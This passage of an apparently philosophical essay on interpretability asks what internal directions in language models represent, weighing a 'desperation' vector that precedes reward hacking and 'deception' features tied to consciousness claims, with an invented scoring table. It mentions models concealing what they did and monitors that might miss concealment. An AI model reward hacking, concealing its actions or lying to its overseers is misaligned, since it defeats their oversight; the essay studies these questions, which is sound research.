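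Her other evidence is stronger. Steering with the desperation vector increased reward hacking with no sign of desperation in the text. Steering against the "calm" vector also increased reward hacking, but the output was full of capitals and broken sentences. In other experiments, the vectors for paranoia and for a perfectionist personality had the same effect on destructive actions, although perfectionism isn't an emotion. A direction for careful situations would explain this, but so would two different states that both make a model hesitate, just as worry and good habits both make people check their work.

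Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it was doing. For these episodes, the system card reports SAE features and descriptions by an activation verbaliser, but doesn't measure the emotion vectors. If the vectors stay flat, monitoring them would miss concealment. This would be important to know, but it wouldn't settle what the desperation vector means, because a vector that means *desperation* should also stay flat when someone calmly conceals something.

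A more direct test would use cases where desperation and having few options don't occur together. A chess player with one legal move left may be calm, and a rich man who has lost his wedding ring may be desperate although he has plenty of options. If the vector's activation is high for the man and low for the player, *desperation* fits better, and the reverse would favour *few options left*. Researchers could then add the vector to the model's activations and ask the model separately how a character feels and how many choices the character has.

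Even a correct label might not describe the model's own condition. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude represents emotion concepts but lacks functional emotions, because emotions in animals reorganise processing by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. This claim about what it takes to have an emotion is compatible with a feature having the content *desperation*. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker, so a full account of the content would also have to include whose desperation it is.

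### Requiring both information and use

One way to avoid conflicts is to require both information and use, as Harding and Yetman do. Yetman also requires behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, so an effect that appears after one prompt but not after three others is weak evidence of content.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a problem for theories like Millikan's, which tie use to a history of selection. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating Swampman, an exact copy of a person. If content depends on evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts have no content. Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true at first, but holds that Swampman's states can gain content as Swampman learns from successes and failures. A network also learns this way in training.

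For the deception features, it matters whether "use" refers to this history or to present effects. Training presumably preserved the features because they helped the model predict text about deception. Their effect on claims of consciousness after an unusual prompt may be a side effect, like a heart's thumping. Either way, the content *I am deceiving the user* doesn't yet qualify, because nobody has shown that the features carry information about the model's own deceptions. Requiring both conditions is useful here because we can then see which measurement is missing.

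The requirement helps less with the emotion vectors. *Desperation* and *few options left* both seem to meet Yetman's two conditions. Those conditions are sufficient for representation, so a direction can represent more than one thing. The requirement excludes labels with support from only one side, so it can't be used to decide between two that have support from both.

### Weighing the criteria against each other

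Researchers can use Lewis's idea of a best overall balance to choose between possible contents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they scored three possible contents for the desperation vector out of 100 on each criterion.

| Content | Activating texts | Effects | Naturalness | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *desperation* | 90 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| *few options left* | 80 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
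| *about to take a shortcut* | 40 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

The third content fits few of the texts, because most stories about desperate people don't involve cheating, but it predicts best what the model does next. A content's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that criterion. With equal weights of 25%, all three contents score 67.5, so the slightest change in the weights decides the matter:

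| Weights for texts, effects, naturalness and charity | *desperation* | *few options left* | *about to take a shortcut* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | **80** | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | 70 | **75** | 65 |
| 25%, 75%, 0, 0 | 60 | 72.5 | **77.5** |
| 35%, 35%, 30%, 0 | **76** | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| 35%, 35%, 0, 30% | 61 | 67.5 | **72.5** |

If only texts and effects count, *desperation* wins when effects have less than a third of the weight, *few options left* wins between one third and two thirds, and *about to take a shortcut* wins above two thirds. If texts and effects count equally and naturalness gets the rest of the weight, *desperation* wins when naturalness has more than 20%. If charity gets the rest instead, *about to take a shortcut* wins when charity has more than 20%.

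The scores raise a similar problem, because nobody knows whether ten points of naturalness should be worth ten points of predictive accuracy, and stretching one criterion's scale has the same effect as raising its weight. Weighing the criteria is still useful as a check. A label that scores highest under almost any weights is safe to use, but one that scores highest only in a narrow range of weights should come with a warning.

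It would be premature to weigh the criteria against each other for the deception features. We can't score charity without assuming an answer to whether the model is conscious, and the score for activating texts isn't evidence about the model's own lies. An average would look precise but hide the assumption about consciousness.

### Ranking them

Ranking the criteria avoids the need for weights, because the most important criterion determines the choice and the others only break ties. In the invented example, putting effects first selects *about to take a shortcut*, and putting activating texts first selects *desperation*. But exact ties are rare, so the first criterion would determine almost every choice, even when its scores differ by less than the measurement error. Treating close scores as ties doesn't quite work either. If scores within 5 points of each other count as tied, 90 ties with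 86 and 86 ties with 82, but 90 doesn't tie with 82.

No fixed order suits all the conditions in which the criteria conflict, because each condition undermines a different kind of evidence. It makes more sense to let the affected evidence give way:

- If two properties coincided in all the labelled texts, those texts can't decide between them, so texts that separate the properties should take over.
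- If a backup pathway exists, a failed ablation counts for little against a clear effect of steering.
- If role-play or training shapes the outputs, charity about those outputs should give way.
- If no English label survives new texts, naturalness for people should give way to naturalness for the model.
- If the model treats a cow as a horse in everything it does next, the activation criterion should give way, because it would count the mistake as a success.
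- If different parts of the network respond to a direction differently, the assumption that it has a single content should give way.

For the deception features, this removes the support from charity, because training shaped both the denials and the affirmations. It also gives the suppression results less weight, to the extent that they came from values the model never reaches. The remaining evidence is that the features respond to texts about deception and have some effect on how the model describes itself. For the emotion vectors, the existing stories don't distinguish *desperation* from *few options left*, so choosing between them requires examples like the chess player.

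This approach uses charity to decide which end of the direction means *true* and which means *false*, since neither effects nor naturalness can settle it. Charity is most reliable where nothing prompts the model to play a role, such as in simple factual statements that it must use to complete a task.

### Letting the purpose decide

A pragmatist might reply that we should choose the criterion that suits our purpose. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) state this view most clearly in *Use and usability*. They distinguish three levels at which researchers in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy speak of representation. At the first, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that later parts of the system could use. At the third, the system actually uses it. They don't regard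 the third level as more correct than the first, since each supports different kinds of research.

They add that the first level does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone wearing glasses that reverse left and right will reach to the wrong side for an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about its location as before.

To predict reward hacking, it may be enough to know that the desperation vector tends to rise beforehand, whatever it represents. To reduce reward hacking, we need to know what happens when we change the vector, and again its name hardly matters. To judge whether a model is lying, though, we need to know what it takes to be true and whether its reply contradicts that. The evidence on the deception features might be good enough for getting a model to talk about experience, but it isn't good enough to establish whether the model was honest.

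Even when we use a vector for a particular purpose, we still need to know what it represents. A monitor has to work in situations that nobody has tested, where *desperation* and *few options left* predict different alarms. A calm chess player with few moves left, for example, should set off the alarm only if the vector represents *few options left*. An engineer who relied on the vector would want to know which reading was right before such a case arose. Whether a particular reply was a lie also can't depend on why someone is asking. So our purpose can affect how much evidence we should collect and which errors matter most, but it gives us little reason to think that the content changes too.

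### Degrees, indeterminacy and new names

Perhaps a direction can represent several things to different degrees. Suppose half the passages in a test describe someone with few options and half describe someone who is desperate, with most passages in one group also in the other. If a high or low value on the vector correctly indicates whether someone has few options in 95% of passages and whether they are desperate in 90%, with false positives as common as false negatives, the value carries about 0.71 bits of information about the first and 0.53 about the second. The model's use of a direction also comes in degrees, which we can measure by how much its behaviour changes when we change the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief can similarly be met to different degrees.

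A graded account describes the emotion vectors better than a single label does. It also fits what Baker and colleagues say about certain cells in the visual cortex, which could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or part of a texture. But we can't tell from degrees of information when the vector is mistaken. When the chess player activates the vector, it is wrong only to the extent that it means *desperation* rather than *few options left*, and a person reading the monitor still has to decide whether to act.

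Another option is to accept, as Lewis did, that some contents are indeterminate. This is reasonable when two labels agree on every input and every intervention. It is too early to conclude this about either case here, because experiments that could separate the contents are easy to describe but nobody has reported running them. The current lack of evidence about what the deception features mean doesn't show that their meaning is indeterminate.

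We could also replace human words with new names. If researchers called Berg and colleagues' features "group Q", they could report that suppressing group Q after a certain prompt makes the model claim to be conscious, and nobody would infer from the name that its denials are lies. A new name is the best choice when every English description fails, as with a category that only the model uses. But researchers can't use the name "group Q" to predict anything about untested cases. They can test the label "deception", and find out if it is wrong, because it implies many things about such cases, including that the features should be active when the model lies.
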